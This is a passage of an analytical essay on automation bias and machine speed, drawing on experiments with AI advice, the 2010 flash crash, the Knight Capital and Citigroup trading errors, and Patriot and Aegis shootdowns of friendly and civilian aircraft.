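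Their first objection is persuasive, and it shows where the nuclear result might apply. An incoming missile is like the stuck valve because both are problems outside the automation that working automation can help solve. When the software labels a friendly aircraft as a missile, the automation itself has failed. The nuclear experiment did not test that kind of failure, which Patriot crews have faced in combat.

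In an earlier exchange, Jamieson and Skraaning also argued that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones, and that nobody can reliably use experimental data to predict how people will perform in them. That doubt also applies to their own simulator. Wickens and colleagues accept that experiments with real operators are scarce and say it is an open question how much the effect matters in real workplaces.

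### Accepting wrong advice

Automation bias can lead someone to miss a problem because no alert sounded, or to follow a wrong recommendation. Complacency, a closely related term, means checking too little because the automation has worked well so far. People can also reject good advice from a machine, which is known as algorithm aversion.

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested how 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, responded to advice on a military task. Participants had to say whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an adversary. They practised five times with feedback and no time limit, then judged ten more aircraft with some features partly or wholly hidden and a limit of 10 or 7 seconds for each.

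After most of these judgements, a supposed teammate recommended an answer. The researchers described the teammate as either an AI or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested and trained or still being tested and trained. The recommendation was right or wrong at random, and participants could keep their first answer or change it.

Participants changed their first answer 23 per cent of the time. Random advice contradicts about half of all first answers, so nearly half of the people it contradicted may have switched. The estimated chance of switching after AI advice was 20 per cent among people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25 per cent among those with somewhat more, and 16 per cent among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the peak to overconfidence among people who know a little about AI.

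But switching is sometimes the right choice, as when a participant drops a wrong answer after correct advice. Participants also had good reason to doubt themselves, since they got an average of only 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, barely better than guessing. Those who got none right switched after AI advice more than 25 per cent of the time, compared with 18 per cent for those who got all five. Some of what looks like trust in AI may be a reasonable response to being bad at identifying aircraft.

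Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin came closer to measuring bias itself in *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026). In 2025 they ran the same experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared the cadets with 702 people of similar age and education from the first survey, held in 2022. The main comparison used only the easier rounds, in which participants could check the answer for themselves.

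Cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 per cent of these trials, and the public did so in 9.0 per cent. These figures understate the risk when the machine is wrong, because many of the trials involved correct advice. The researchers estimated that cadets would follow wrong advice 8.3 per cent of the time and the public 18.2 per cent, after adjusting for differences between the groups.

Cadets also paid more attention than the public to how well tested the adviser was. They switched 8.5 per cent of the time when it was described as extensively tested and 4.6 per cent when it was described as still in testing. For the public, the two rates were almost the same (11.7 and 11.4 per cent).

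Military training may explain the difference, but the comparison cannot prove it. The surveys were three years apart, and the cadets knew more about AI and scored higher in practice, at 77 per cent against 52 per cent for the public. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores and knowledge of AI, but cadets could differ from other young people in ways the survey did not measure. The cadets are also students, without years of experience at an operator's console.

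Kahn and colleagues report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of trials, far more often than they followed wrong advice. This figure probably exaggerates algorithm aversion. Each person had five easier rounds, and four of the nine conditions involved AI advice, so 702 people should have produced about 1,560 rounds with AI advice. Kahn and colleagues count 1,592, so they seem to have included people whose first answer already agreed with the AI and who had nothing to change.

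The experiment also could not test whether people miss a problem when no alert sounds, because participants could revise an answer only after receiving advice. In air defence, an example would be an operator not spotting an aircraft or missile that the software had failed to detect.

### Advice that arrives too fast to question

The timing of advice may also affect whether people check it. In *The Timing Dependencies of Trust* (Baker, Hinton and colleagues, 2026), 17 volunteers with an average age of 24 used a virtual-reality headset to watch a dim landscape from a simulated drone. When an object came into view, a marker appeared over it and turned red if an AI classified the object as a target or blue if it did not. The volunteers had 2.5 seconds to give their own answer.

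One AI gave its classification instantly, and the other took roughly a second or more. Both were sometimes wrong, and the researchers had told the volunteers so. The bottom row of the table combines the reported scores with each AI's programmed accuracy.

| | Fast AI | Slow AI |
|---|---|---|
| Delay before its advice | none | 0.9–1.6 seconds |
| Programmed accuracy of the AI | 78% | 90% |
| Volunteers' accuracy when the AI was right | 87.1% | 90.3% |
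| Volunteers' accuracy when the AI was wrong | 50.2% | 61.1% |
| Volunteers' overall accuracy (arithmetic) | about 79% | about 87% |

Baker and colleagues say that slow advice gave people time to form their own view first, while fast advice caused "blind compliance". That phrase is too strong. With only two possible answers, a volunteer who always followed wrong advice would score zero, so a score of 50 per cent suggests that people resisted the advice about half the time.

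The experiment also can't isolate the effect of speed, because the slow AI was more accurate. Volunteers resisted the slow AI's mistakes more often, even though its higher accuracy might have been expected to make them trust it more. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found more automation bias with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. The volunteers' resistance fits the idea that the delay helped, but a simpler explanation is that some of them answered before the AI's advice appeared. The result is only suggestive, because there were so few participants and the methods section is inconsistent about how demanding the task was.

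The bottom row raises the more basic question of whether human checks improve decisions made under time pressure. The volunteers scored only about one percentage point more than the fast AI alone, and almost three points less than the slow AI alone. They corrected some of its mistakes but overruled it more often when it was right. Bainbridge cites an older experiment in which computer assistance made the whole system perform worse, because operators still made the decisions themselves and had the extra work of checking the computer.

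The volunteers were not trained air defence operators, who might do better. But the time limit was realistic, since the operator facing four fast missiles in the earlier example had about 3.5 seconds for each, only a second more than the volunteers had.

Adding people may not help much either. Baker and colleagues combined the volunteers' recorded answers into simulated teams of eight. These teams were right only 74 per cent of the time when the fast AI was wrong, compared with 100 per cent when the slow AI was wrong, because the fast AI's advice tended to mislead many members at once. The members never worked together, so real teams could behave differently. Still, a second officer who approves launches from the same display may offer little protection if the display was wrong when both officers first looked at it.

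## What went wrong when trading programs outran their owners?

Three well-documented accidents in automated trading lasted between about 5 and 45 minutes, long enough for a person to press a stop button. But the people involved mostly didn't understand what the programs were doing until the programs had already traded billions of dollars' worth of shares or futures.

### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

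On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share indices were already down more than 4 per cent when they fell another 5 or 6 per cent within minutes, then rebounded almost as fast. The main official account is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by staff of the CFTC and SEC, the federal regulators of futures and securities.

Their account begins at 2:32 p.m. in New York, when a large investor started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The E-mini is the Chicago futures contract on the S&P 500. Mother Jones (2010) identified the seller as Waddell & Reed Financial of Kansas.

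The chairman of the CFTC testified that month that an investor could choose such an algorithm with a few clicks on a drop-down menu. The settings might include a time limit and a cap on the order's share of market volume. In this case, the program was set to sell 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, with no limit on price or time.

Investors use volume rules to avoid moving the price. The program sells quickly when many others are trading and slowly when few are, on the assumption that heavy trading means plenty of willing buyers. That assumption failed on 6 May. Many of the early buyers were high-frequency traders, firms whose programs trade very often and hold positions only briefly. They soon wanted to resell, and with few long-term buyers around, they sold largely to each other, which regulators compared to a game of hot potato. Each resale added to the volume, which led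 the program to sell more contracts.

A simplified calculation shows how strong this feedback can be. Suppose other investors trade 10,000 contracts a minute, the program sells 9 per cent of the previous minute's total volume, and high-frequency traders resell each of its contracts *k* times within the minute. The program's sales then settle at

sales per minute = (0.09 × 10,000) ÷ (1 − 0.09 × (1 + k))

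With no resales, that is about 990 contracts a minute. With five resales it is about 1,960, and with ten it is 90,000. With eleven or more, sales keep growing until the program runs out of contracts. These numbers are invented, but they show that a rule meant to keep an order small relative to the market can fail badly if the order itself generates much of the trading.

The sale on 6 May took about 20 minutes. On an earlier occasion, the same investor had taken more than five hours to sell 75,000 contracts, combining manual trading with algorithms that factored in price and time as well as volume.

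Between 2:32 and 2:45, according to the CFTC and SEC, long-term sellers sold over 80,000 E-mini contracts net, while long-term buyers bought only about 50,000. High-frequency traders were unlikely to fill the gap of 30,000. Sixteen of their accounts did almost a third of the day's E-mini trading, but together they rarely held more than about 3,000 contracts. In one 14-second period just before the price hit bottom, they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. By then, standing orders to buy had shrunk to less than 1 per cent of their level that morning. The E-mini fell more than 5 per cent in four and a half minutes.

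At 2:45:28, an automatic rule at the Chicago exchange paused trading in the E-mini for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and then began to rise.

The pause lasted five seconds, less time than the captain of the USS Mason had to decide about a ballistic missile, so few traders can have used it to work out what was happening. It probably helped by interrupting the rapid resales and giving new buy orders time to arrive. This is hard to prove from one event, since bargain hunters might have arrived then anyway. The seller's program kept selling after the pause. It had sold about 35,000 contracts before the pause, and it sold the other 40,000 or so by about 2:51, at more than twice the earlier rate, while prices were rising.

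Trouble in individual shares lasted longer. Many market makers had set their programs to stop trading if prices moved too far, so that people could assess the situation before restarting them. Each pause was sensible for the firm, but together they removed buyers from a falling market. Some orders then met placeholder quotes, which market makers had posted at absurd prices because they had to quote something. A few shares traded for a cent, and others for $100,000.

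Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades, in over 300 securities, that had been made at prices at least 60 per cent away from their 2:40 level. This helped investors who had sold for a cent, but not those who had sold at 55 per cent below the 2:40 price.

### Who or what caused the crash?

The joint report's emphasis on one large sell order was controversial. The order's size alone cannot explain the crash, because the seller had sold as many contracts before without a crash. The speed of the selling is a better explanation, but the program sold even faster during the recovery.

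The sell order may well have started the fall, but trading by other long-term investors also suggests that a shortage of buyers turned it into a crash. In the 23 minutes of recovery, long-term sellers sold more than 110,000 contracts net, or about 4,800 a minute, less than a quarter below the rate of about 6,200 a minute during the fall. Long-term buyers raised their purchases from about 3,800 a minute to 4,800. Prices could rise despite heavy selling once enough buyers had returned.

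CME Group's *What Happened on May 6th?* (2010) defended the futures market four days after the crash. CME, which owns the exchange where the E-mini trades, compared the contract with SPY, the large fund that tracks the same index. It reported that trading volume was 300 to 400 per cent greater in the E-mini than in SPY around the time of the crash, and near 800 per cent of SPY's volume at the peak. CME had an interest in showing that its market had held up well, but volume is weak evidence for that because it includes contracts that high-frequency traders pass back and forth, and it peaked at about the time when standing orders to buy had almost vanished.

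High-frequency traders probably made the fall steeper, because they sold what they had just bought and competed with the large seller for the few buyers left. They did not start the selling, and their holdings were too small to account for it. A firm that can afford to hold only a few thousand contracts has to sell when it reaches its limit, and these firms had no obligation to keep buying.

Another explanation emerged five years later, when US authorities charged Navinder Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in London. Sarao had used a program to place large E-mini sell orders that he intended to cancel before anyone could trade with them. This practice, called spoofing, makes it look as though many people want to sell. According to the charges, his program ran for more than two hours on 6 May, and at times its orders made up at least a fifth of the visible sell orders. He pleaded guilty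 in 2016.

Sarao's orders could have discouraged buyers. But he switched the program off at about 2:40, before the steepest part of the fall, and he used similar methods on many other days without a crash. His orders may have helped to weaken the market, but they do not explain why it crashed when it did.

These explanations are compatible. The market could have been short of buyers, partly because of spoofing, when a large sell order governed by a badly chosen rule arrived, and high-frequency trading could have sped up the resulting fall in prices.

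### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

The next accident involved one firm's faulty software. Knight Capital was a US broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. One of its systems, a router called SMARS, took large customer orders and split them into smaller ones, which it sent to exchanges until it had filled the original order. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the failure over nine years:

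1. In 2003, Knight stopped using a function of the router called Power Peg, but left its code on the servers.
2. In 2005, Knight moved the counter that stopped Power Peg when an order was complete. Nobody tested whether Power Peg still worked without it.
3. In July 2012, Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange program for small investors' orders. The code reused a flag (a yes-or-no setting attached to an order) that had once switched on Power Peg.
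4. A technician copied the new code to seven of the router's eight servers and missed the last one. Nobody checked the work.
5. On 1 August, customers' orders with the flag reached the eighth server and started Power Peg. Without its counter, it kept sending orders to the market long after it had filled the originals.

Only 212 customer orders went through the faulty code, but they produced more than 4 million trades in about 45 minutes, or roughly 19,000 trades per order and 1,500 a second. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy. It had also sold short another $3.15 billion, meaning it had sold shares it did not own and would have to buy back.

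The unwanted positions cost Knight over $460 million, an average of about $10.2 million for each of the 45 minutes. The average is only a rough guide to what a minute of hesitation cost, because the true rate must have varied and the full loss was clear only after Knight had got rid of the positions. Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital's massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013) reports that the loss pushed the firm to the edge of bankruptcy. The $12 million fine equalled about 70 seconds of losses at that average rate. According to the SEC (2013), it was the first penalty under the US market access rule, which requires brokers to control the risks of their connections to exchanges.

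Knight had its first chance to catch the error 89 minutes before the market opened at 9:30 a.m. Starting at 8:01, an internal system sent staff 97 e-mails that named the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". But the firm had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived. Nobody used them to diagnose the problem after the open either.

Senior staff at Knight saw positions piling up in one of the firm's accounts as soon as trading began. Their monitoring screen sent no alerts, fell behind when trading was heavy, and did not show the account's $2 million limit, so users had to remember it. At that morning's average rate, the account would have passed the limit in less than a second, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could block an order.

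They then had trouble finding the cause, because the account held positions from several sources and the new ones were hard to trace. While the router was still trading, the technology team tried removing the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly. Orders with the flag then started Power Peg on those servers too.

This attempted fix shows why more time helped less than it should have. Forty-five minutes is long enough for a person to make a simple reaction more than 12,000 times, but the technicians acted on a wrong theory. The fault was in the old code, and the new code they blamed had been keeping it switched off. Their first guess was reasonable because the system failed on the day of a change, and removing the newest code is a common remedy in such cases.

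Knight could have limited the damage without finding the fault, by disconnecting the router from the market. The SEC found that the firm had no procedures to guide staff in a serious incident, and said technicians needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. The router handled at least 1 per cent of trading in US-listed shares, so disconnecting it would have interrupted customers' business. Without guidance, that was a hard decision, because someone would have had to take responsibility for the interruption before knowing what was wrong. If Knight had disconnected the router after 5 minutes, it would have lost about $51 million at the average rate of loss.

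Knight had dealt with earlier errors too narrowly. In October 2011, one of its desks mistakenly used data from a weekend test to produce live quotes the following Monday, which cost the firm nearly $7.5 million. Knight changed the system involved but did not ask whether its other systems could send mistaken orders. One of its trading groups already had an automatic shutdown for some strategies if losses passed a limit, but the router had nothing similar.

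The SEC's account comes from a settlement in which Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings. Some of the SEC's claims are also hindsight, such as its view that a second technician's check could have prevented the accident. A check would probably have found the missed server, but it might not have found Power Peg, which had been on the servers unused for nine years.

### Citigroup's $444 billion order

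At Knight, the software traded without anyone's approval. At Citigroup in London ten years later, a trader approved the mistaken trade twice.

On 2 May 2022, a public holiday in Britain, a Citigroup trader wanted to sell $58 million of European shares to offset part of the risk from a client's order. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the Prudential Regulation Authority later fined the bank's London subsidiary a total of about £61.6 million, and each published a detailed account in a *Final Notice* (2024). Citigroup did not dispute the FCA's findings.

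The order screen had one box for a value in dollars and another for a number of index units. The trader meant to order $58 million but typed 58 million into the box for units. Each unit was worth about $7,684, so the system created about $444 billion of orders across 349 stocks, more than 7,600 times the intended amount.

The trader checked the order but missed the error. One field on the screen normally multiplied the number of units by the index price. The price data were unavailable that morning, so the system used −1 instead, and the field showed −58,000,000, the number the trader expected. Other fields showed the correct value, but the trader did not look at them. This is close to automation bias, although the matching number gave the trader some reason for confidence.

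A pop-up then displayed 711 warnings, only 18 of them visible without scrolling. Of the 711, 65 were for hard blocks, which no trader could override. The rest were for soft blocks, which the trader could override all at once. The one warning meant to show the basket's total value was at the bottom of the list and showed only that market data were missing.

Reading all 711 warnings at one a second would have taken almost 12 minutes. The pop-up appeared at 08:56, and the orders began to reach Citigroup's trading system at 08:56:40. Before then, the trader overrode the soft blocks and clicked "OK" on a final confirmation, which showed the remaining total of about $196 billion.

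Citigroup's system held the orders until the trader approved them, with no time limit. Unlike an operator facing an incoming missile, the trader had time to read the warnings, but the safeguard still failed. The system put hundreds of warnings in one box with one button to dismiss them, which encouraged the trader to treat the step as routine.

Automatic controls stopped most of the mistake, as the figures from the FCA show:

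| Stage | Stock orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Basket as entered | 349 | $444bn |
| Stopped by hard blocks | 58 | $248bn |
| Refused by the trading system | 7 | $7bn |
| Suspended after trading began | 242 | $163bn |
| Still free to trade at cancellation | 42 | $24.6bn |
| Sold before cancellation | parts of 283 | $1.4bn |

The controls blocked or suspended about 94 per cent of the basket's value. The selling algorithm prevented much of the remaining harm by spreading the sales over the rest of the day, in amounts based on each share's average past volume. Unlike the rule in the 2010 flash crash, such a schedule does not speed up when the program's own sales increase trading volume.

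Even so, Citigroup sold about 24 times as much as the trader intended. An index of European shares fell just over 4 per cent within five minutes of the first sales. The timing and the thin trading on a British holiday make a connection likely, though the regulators say only that the fall coincided with the sales. Citigroup lost $48 million, or about $3.5 million a minute over the 14 minutes, roughly a third of Knight's rate.

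The bank also had staff who watched for such errors. Those who usually monitored the trading system were on leave, and another desk had taken over eight minutes before the accident. That desk received 284 alerts in six seconds, each about an order worth more than $25 million. The screen showed that they all came from one trader, but nobody passed them on. While the market fell, the desk's staff phoned colleagues and read newswires to find out what was happening. They learned of Citigroup's part only after the trader had cancelled the order.

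A separate team monitored the bank's trading for signs of a disorderly market. Its software had filtered out 226 of the 234 suspension alerts, according to the Prudential Regulation Authority. The team e-mailed the other desk at 09:31, 20 minutes after the cancellation, and followed up four hours later. The filtering removed most of the evidence that something unusual was happening, although filtering is a sensible way to deal with too many alerts.

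The trader found the error while checking a junior colleague's work. At 09:07, a risk screen that should have shown a position of about $1.1 billion in the client trade's favour showed $800 million in the opposite direction, and rising. The trader went back to the order, understood the mistake and, after several attempts, cancelled the order at 09:10:30. The trader had taken more than 10 minutes to notice the problem and about three and a half more to understand and stop it. The trader, who knew what the position should have been, had a much better chance of spotting the error than monitors who saw only that the orders were large.

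A hard block on the total value of a basket would have prevented the accident. Citigroup's equivalent desk in New York had used one since 2013, set at $4 billion by the time of the accident, but the bank had never introduced it in London. The London desk had a hard limit of $2 billion on each stock order within a basket, which was too high to block most of the orders. After the accident, the bank cut that limit to $250 million.

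Automatic limits act at machine speed, but people also have to choose them well and keep them up to date. In March 2020, as the pandemic made prices more volatile, Citigroup raised the price move that would suspend trading in a stock from 5 to 15 per cent, and nobody reviewed the new threshold until after the accident. The Prudential Regulation Authority also found that, over about 14 months, the bank's equity derivatives traders had changed a maximum-value limit 985 times without the required approval.

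### Crashes that last less than 1.5 seconds

These accidents lasted long enough for people to notice, but many sudden price moves do not. In 2013, Johnson and colleagues reported 18,520 crashes and spikes in US share prices between 2006 and 2011, or more than ten a trading day, each lasting less than 1.5 seconds. They counted a crash when a share's price ticked down at least ten times in a row and fell by more than 0.8 per cent, and a spike when it ticked up at least ten times in a row and rose by more than 0.8 per cent.

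The number of events rose sharply at durations below about a second, close to the limit of human response. Johnson and colleagues took this as a sign that markets behave differently at speeds where only machines can trade, with groups of programs reacting to each other. On this view, the 2010 flash crash was a large, slow example of something that happens many times a day.

A simpler explanation involves a type of order called an intermarket sweep. US rules generally require a broker to respect the best price on every exchange, but they don't protect the next-best prices behind it. A broker in a hurry can use a sweep to let an exchange fill the order immediately at successively worse prices, without checking elsewhere, as long as the broker also sends orders to any exchange with a better protected price.

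Suppose buyers on one exchange are waiting at $50.00, $49.95 and so on down to $49.50. A single large sweep order to sell could use up the bids at all eleven prices within a few milliseconds. The price would tick down ten times in a row and fall by 1 per cent, which would count as a crash under the definition even if no other program had reacted.

Trade prices alone are not enough to tell these explanations apart, because one large order and a chain of reactions can produce the same sequence of price changes. Records that identify who sent each order would help, like the exchange messages that Aquilina and colleagues used to find races in London. Until someone examines enough of these events with such records, the count is good evidence that very short price jumps were common, but weak evidence that groups of machines triggered each other's trades.

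If a single sweep order caused the price jump, its owner could have prevented it by setting a worst acceptable price before sending the order. No single owner could have been sure of preventing a jump that several firms' programs caused together.

### Which kind of speed problem was it?

The opening section distinguished actions too fast for a person to stop, overload, and interaction between machines. The cases fit these categories unevenly.

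| Event | Length | Main speed problem | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flash crash, E-mini futures | 4.5 minutes for the steepest fall | Interaction | Automatic five-second pause, then buyers returned |
| Knight Capital | 45 minutes | Single orders too fast to stop | Staff stopped the router |
| Citigroup | 14 minutes | Overload from warnings and alerts | The trader cancelled the order |
| Jumps counted by Johnson and colleagues | Under 1.5 seconds | Too fast to stop, possibly through interaction | Over before anyone could react |

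The harm in the flash crash came from trading programs acting together, and even the market makers' safety pauses made it worse. Only the exchange could stop the whole cycle at once.

Knight fits the first category only if the unit is a single order. Nobody could have vetoed 1,500 trades a second one by one, but anyone with the authority could have stopped all of them with one decision. For an accident of this kind, a rough rule is

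loss = loss per minute × minutes until someone stops the program

The firm was confused for 45 minutes, and its software traded fast enough in that time to make the loss very large. A manual trading desk could have been confused for just as long and lost a small fraction of the money.

The pace of events had little to do with the trader's overload at Citigroup, because the trader received 711 warnings but faced no deadline. The monitoring desk did face a burst of 284 alerts, at 47 a second. Extra staff would not have read them all in time either, but nobody needed to, because they all had the same cause. One message reporting that a single trader had just sent $189 billion of orders would have been easier to understand than all of them.

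## What do mistaken shootdowns show about automatic and human-approved fire?

Missile defences have shot down friendly and civilian aircraft both when a computer fired and when people decided to fire. Requiring a person to approve each launch might have prevented one of four well-documented shootdowns between 1988 and 2024. In the other three, people seem to have made the decision with information that was wrong, missing or misread.

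### Patriot's two modes

In Patriot's semi-automatic mode, the computer identifies and ranks threats, but nothing launches until an operator authorises it. In automatic mode, the system fires at any target that meets its criteria unless the operator stops it. The operator can also abort a missile in flight for a short time after launch.

In semi-automatic mode, an operator must approve the shot but need not identify the target. An operator can identify it by hand, using a track's position, speed, electronic emissions and response to IFF ("identification friend or foe", a radio challenge that friendly aircraft answer automatically). If the computer identifies it, the operator approves a shot at something software has already labelled.

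An engineer at Patriot's main contractor told Hawley that the logic of the system's automatic mode was adapted from Safeguard, a defence against nuclear missiles that the United States deployed briefly in the 1970s. Once someone gave permission to start, Safeguard's computer ran most of the battle. That made sense at the edge of space during a nuclear attack, when almost everything on the radar would be hostile and one miss could kill a great many people, but Patriot works at lower altitudes, where aircraft fly.

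The same software can be safe in one of these settings and dangerous in the other. Suppose it mistakes a harmless object for a missile once in 10,000 times and never misses a real one. In a nuclear attack with 1,000 warheads and 100 harmless objects, the expected number of false alarms is 0.01. For the 2003 Iraq war, the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, counted 41,000 coalition flights and nine engagements of ballistic missiles in 30 days. If the software had one chance to misidentify each flight, it would produce about four false alarms in addition to the nine real engagements, so nearly a third of its targets would be friendly aircraft.

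The error rate in this example is invented, and each flight gave more than one chance for error. The board thought the roughly 60 deployed Patriot units might have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. Even a tiny error rate per observation could therefore lead to a few shootdowns.

When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it told crews in its guidance not to use automatic mode. Upgrades from 1988 allowed the system to engage short-range ballistic missiles, and in the 1991 Gulf War crews used automatic mode against Iraqi Scuds. Hawley heard of close calls with friendly aircraft, but Patriot shot none down, and the Army was confident after the war. By 2002, Army guidance made automatic engagement the default, according to CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a 2024 study from a Georgetown University research centre.

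Tests had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified what it tracked, but that information did not reach operators' training (Hawley, 2007, *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*). Hawley quotes a summary of the prevailing culture: "Reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question."

### The Tornado

In the early hours of 23 March 2003, a Patriot missile destroyed a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait and killed both crew members. The military calls an attack on one's own or allied forces fratricide. The fullest public account is the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the British inquiry.

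The Tornado had just begun its descent when Patriot's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on a radar's transmissions. The criteria were based on the many such missiles available worldwide, not just those Iraq was known to have, and were broad enough for a descending jet to meet them. The Patriot crew's screen showed the symbol for a missile coming directly at them.

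The crew had about one minute to decide. The battery sent an IFF challenge and got no reply, and the crew fired under the rules for self-defence.

The British board concluded that the Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that the cockpit display did not show. Ground staff had checked the encrypted mode before the flight and found it working. Coalition aircraft also used an unencrypted mode, but the battery had not loaded the codes for it. The board thought the missing codes made the accident more likely, although they could have helped only if the fault had left that mode working.

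The battery's communications equipment was also still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach battalion headquarters only through a radio relay at a nearby battery. The board thought a wider picture of the airspace would probably have helped them recognise a friendly aircraft that had no working IFF. The Tornado had followed the published route home, but its planners had not allowed for the Patriots' positions.

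Accounts differ on whether a person or the computer fired. Breaking Defense's *Artificial Stupidity* says Patriot batteries were in automatic mode at the time, and Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* concludes that automation and its speed were probably enough to cause the loss. The British summary says the crew launched the missile. CSET reports that in some of the 2003 incidents Patriot was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the shot. The British account deserves more weight because the board had the wreckage, the flight data and statements from American witnesses.

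If that version is right, human approval failed because it came too soon and with too little information. According to the board, if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the crew thought a missile was flying at them, and if they had been right, waiting might have killed them. American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US investigators found the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules, and that the military disciplined nobody.

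Two days after the Tornado was lost, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16. Its pilot mistook the battery for an enemy one and hit it with a missile, so this was also a human error. Nobody was hurt.

### A safeguard that fired the missile

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders left Patriot's automatic mode on but ordered crews to keep the launchers on standby. The computer could still select a target, but no missile could launch until someone returned a launcher to "ready", which in effect added a consent rule on top of a veto rule. Hawley says the commanders apparently wanted a second look before anything fired.

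On 2 April, two US Navy F/A-18s were flying back to their carrier near Karbala in central Iraq. In Hawley's account, the safeguard then failed in four steps:

1. Patriot reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. Interference between radars had created the track.
2. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant only to prepare.
3. The batteries under him were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first launcher to become ready fired.
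4. The interceptor was a type that destroys its target by colliding with it. Near the end of its flight, it switched on its own seeker to look for the missile, found one of the F/A-18s instead and killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

Standby blocked the launch but did not cancel the computer's decision to fire. Lifting standby therefore approved the launch, even though the order to do so sounded like preparation. Under an ordinary consent rule, a crew can ready the launchers and then decide whether to fire. The improvised rule merged those two steps, so it worked only if the tactical director remembered, under pressure, which mode the batteries were in. Hawley says the director either did not know or forgot.

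US Central Command (CENTCOM), which ran the war, described the decision differently. According to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), CENTCOM's summary said that one battery reported the jet as a missile and the command centre also designated it as one. Seconds later, a battery nearer the front also identified it as a missile. The matching reports made everyone more confident, and the command centre ordered two missiles fired.

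The accounts may describe the same order, since an order to make the launchers ready had the effect of an order to fire. But they suggest different answers about whether human approval would have helped. A separate launch command would have given the director another chance to stop if he only wanted to prepare the launchers, but if he already intended to fire, he would probably have given that command too.

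The agreement between the batteries was also weaker evidence than it seemed. *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of how software contributes to military accidents, explains that Patriot radars operating close together and following the same aircraft could produce "ghost tracks" that looked like ballistic missiles. If two batteries each have a 1 per cent chance of reporting a false missile and their errors are independent, both will be wrong at the same time in 1 in 10,000 cases. If the same interference affects both, the chance could be close to 1 per cent.

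An Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director because it believed there was enough evidence after the launch for him to stop the engagement. Hawley called the reprimand unwarranted and the reasoning a case of hindsight bias, the tendency to think an outcome was easier to foresee than it was. He argued that the crews had done what the Army trained them to do, and doubted that the launch crew knew for certain that they had engaged an F/A-18. CENTCOM later said the case did not warrant disciplinary action.

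Hawley's argument about blame is persuasive. Patriot allows crews to abort a missile to correct a mistaken launch, but someone has to suspect a mistake first. The director had reports from several places of a missile, and little time to find out that the reports had the same cause.

The Air Force imposed its consent rule after this second shootdown, but no more ballistic missiles came during the war, so crews never had to get approval in time to intercept one.

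### Were the accidents predictable?

Hawley describes the 2003 fratricides as "normal accidents", a term from the sociologist Charles Perrow. In a system with many interacting parts and little slack between steps, accidents are inevitable because some combinations of failures will surprise everyone. *Machine Failing* accepts this explanation for the ghost tracks, which would have been hard to discover during development, but not for Patriot's trouble in telling friends from enemies. Operators and pilots already knew about the problem, and the Defense Science Board was "puzzled" that poor IFF performance in many exercises had never led to a robust fix.

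*Machine Failing* puts more of the blame on how the Pentagon bought the software. The developer wrote it to a fixed specification, and operators tried it only when it was too late to change most of the design. The remaining work then fell to the crews, although nobody had established whether they could do it.

The two explanations conflict less than they seem to. Hawley makes the same criticism of the buying process, and he warned about automatic mode in a 1992 paper. He recalls a specialist on the Army's investigation telling him that the paper had predicted everything that later happened to Patriot. But he also says that his field is good at predicting kinds of error and bad at predicting when they will occur.

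Training made it harder for crews to catch the errors. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), tactical control officers had trained mainly for ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills they needed to track everything else in the air had faded. The Army board also criticised an emphasis on "rote drills", which give operators little practice in recognising false alarms if they cover only real missiles.

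### What the crew of the Vincennes believed

On 3 July 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes fired two missiles at Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people aboard. The crew had mistaken the airliner for an Iranian F-14 fighter. They decided to fire about four minutes after it appeared on radar.

The Vincennes carried Aegis, the Navy's system for tracking air threats and directing missiles at them. Aegis data correctly showed the aircraft climbing, as an airliner would after take-off, but the crew reported that it was descending towards the ship, as an attacking fighter might. CSET also says that Aegis had identified the aircraft as civilian.

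*Machine Failing* describes several ways the crew could have misread correct data. The display showed altitude but not whether it was rising or falling, so operators had to compare readings taken at different times. An engineer on the project had fought unsuccessfully to include an indicator of whether altitude was rising or falling. Someone might also have mistaken the falling distance to the aircraft for a falling altitude.

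Another possibility is that an operator confused two aircraft because the airliner's track number changed. According to a later reconstruction, Aegis automatically replaced the airliner's number, 4474, with one that another US ship had used for the same aircraft. It then gave 4474 to a Navy aircraft landing on a carrier far away. If an operator read 11,000 feet for the airliner, then asked again for track 4474 and got 4,000 feet for the Navy aircraft, the two correct readings would wrongly suggest that the airliner was diving steeply.

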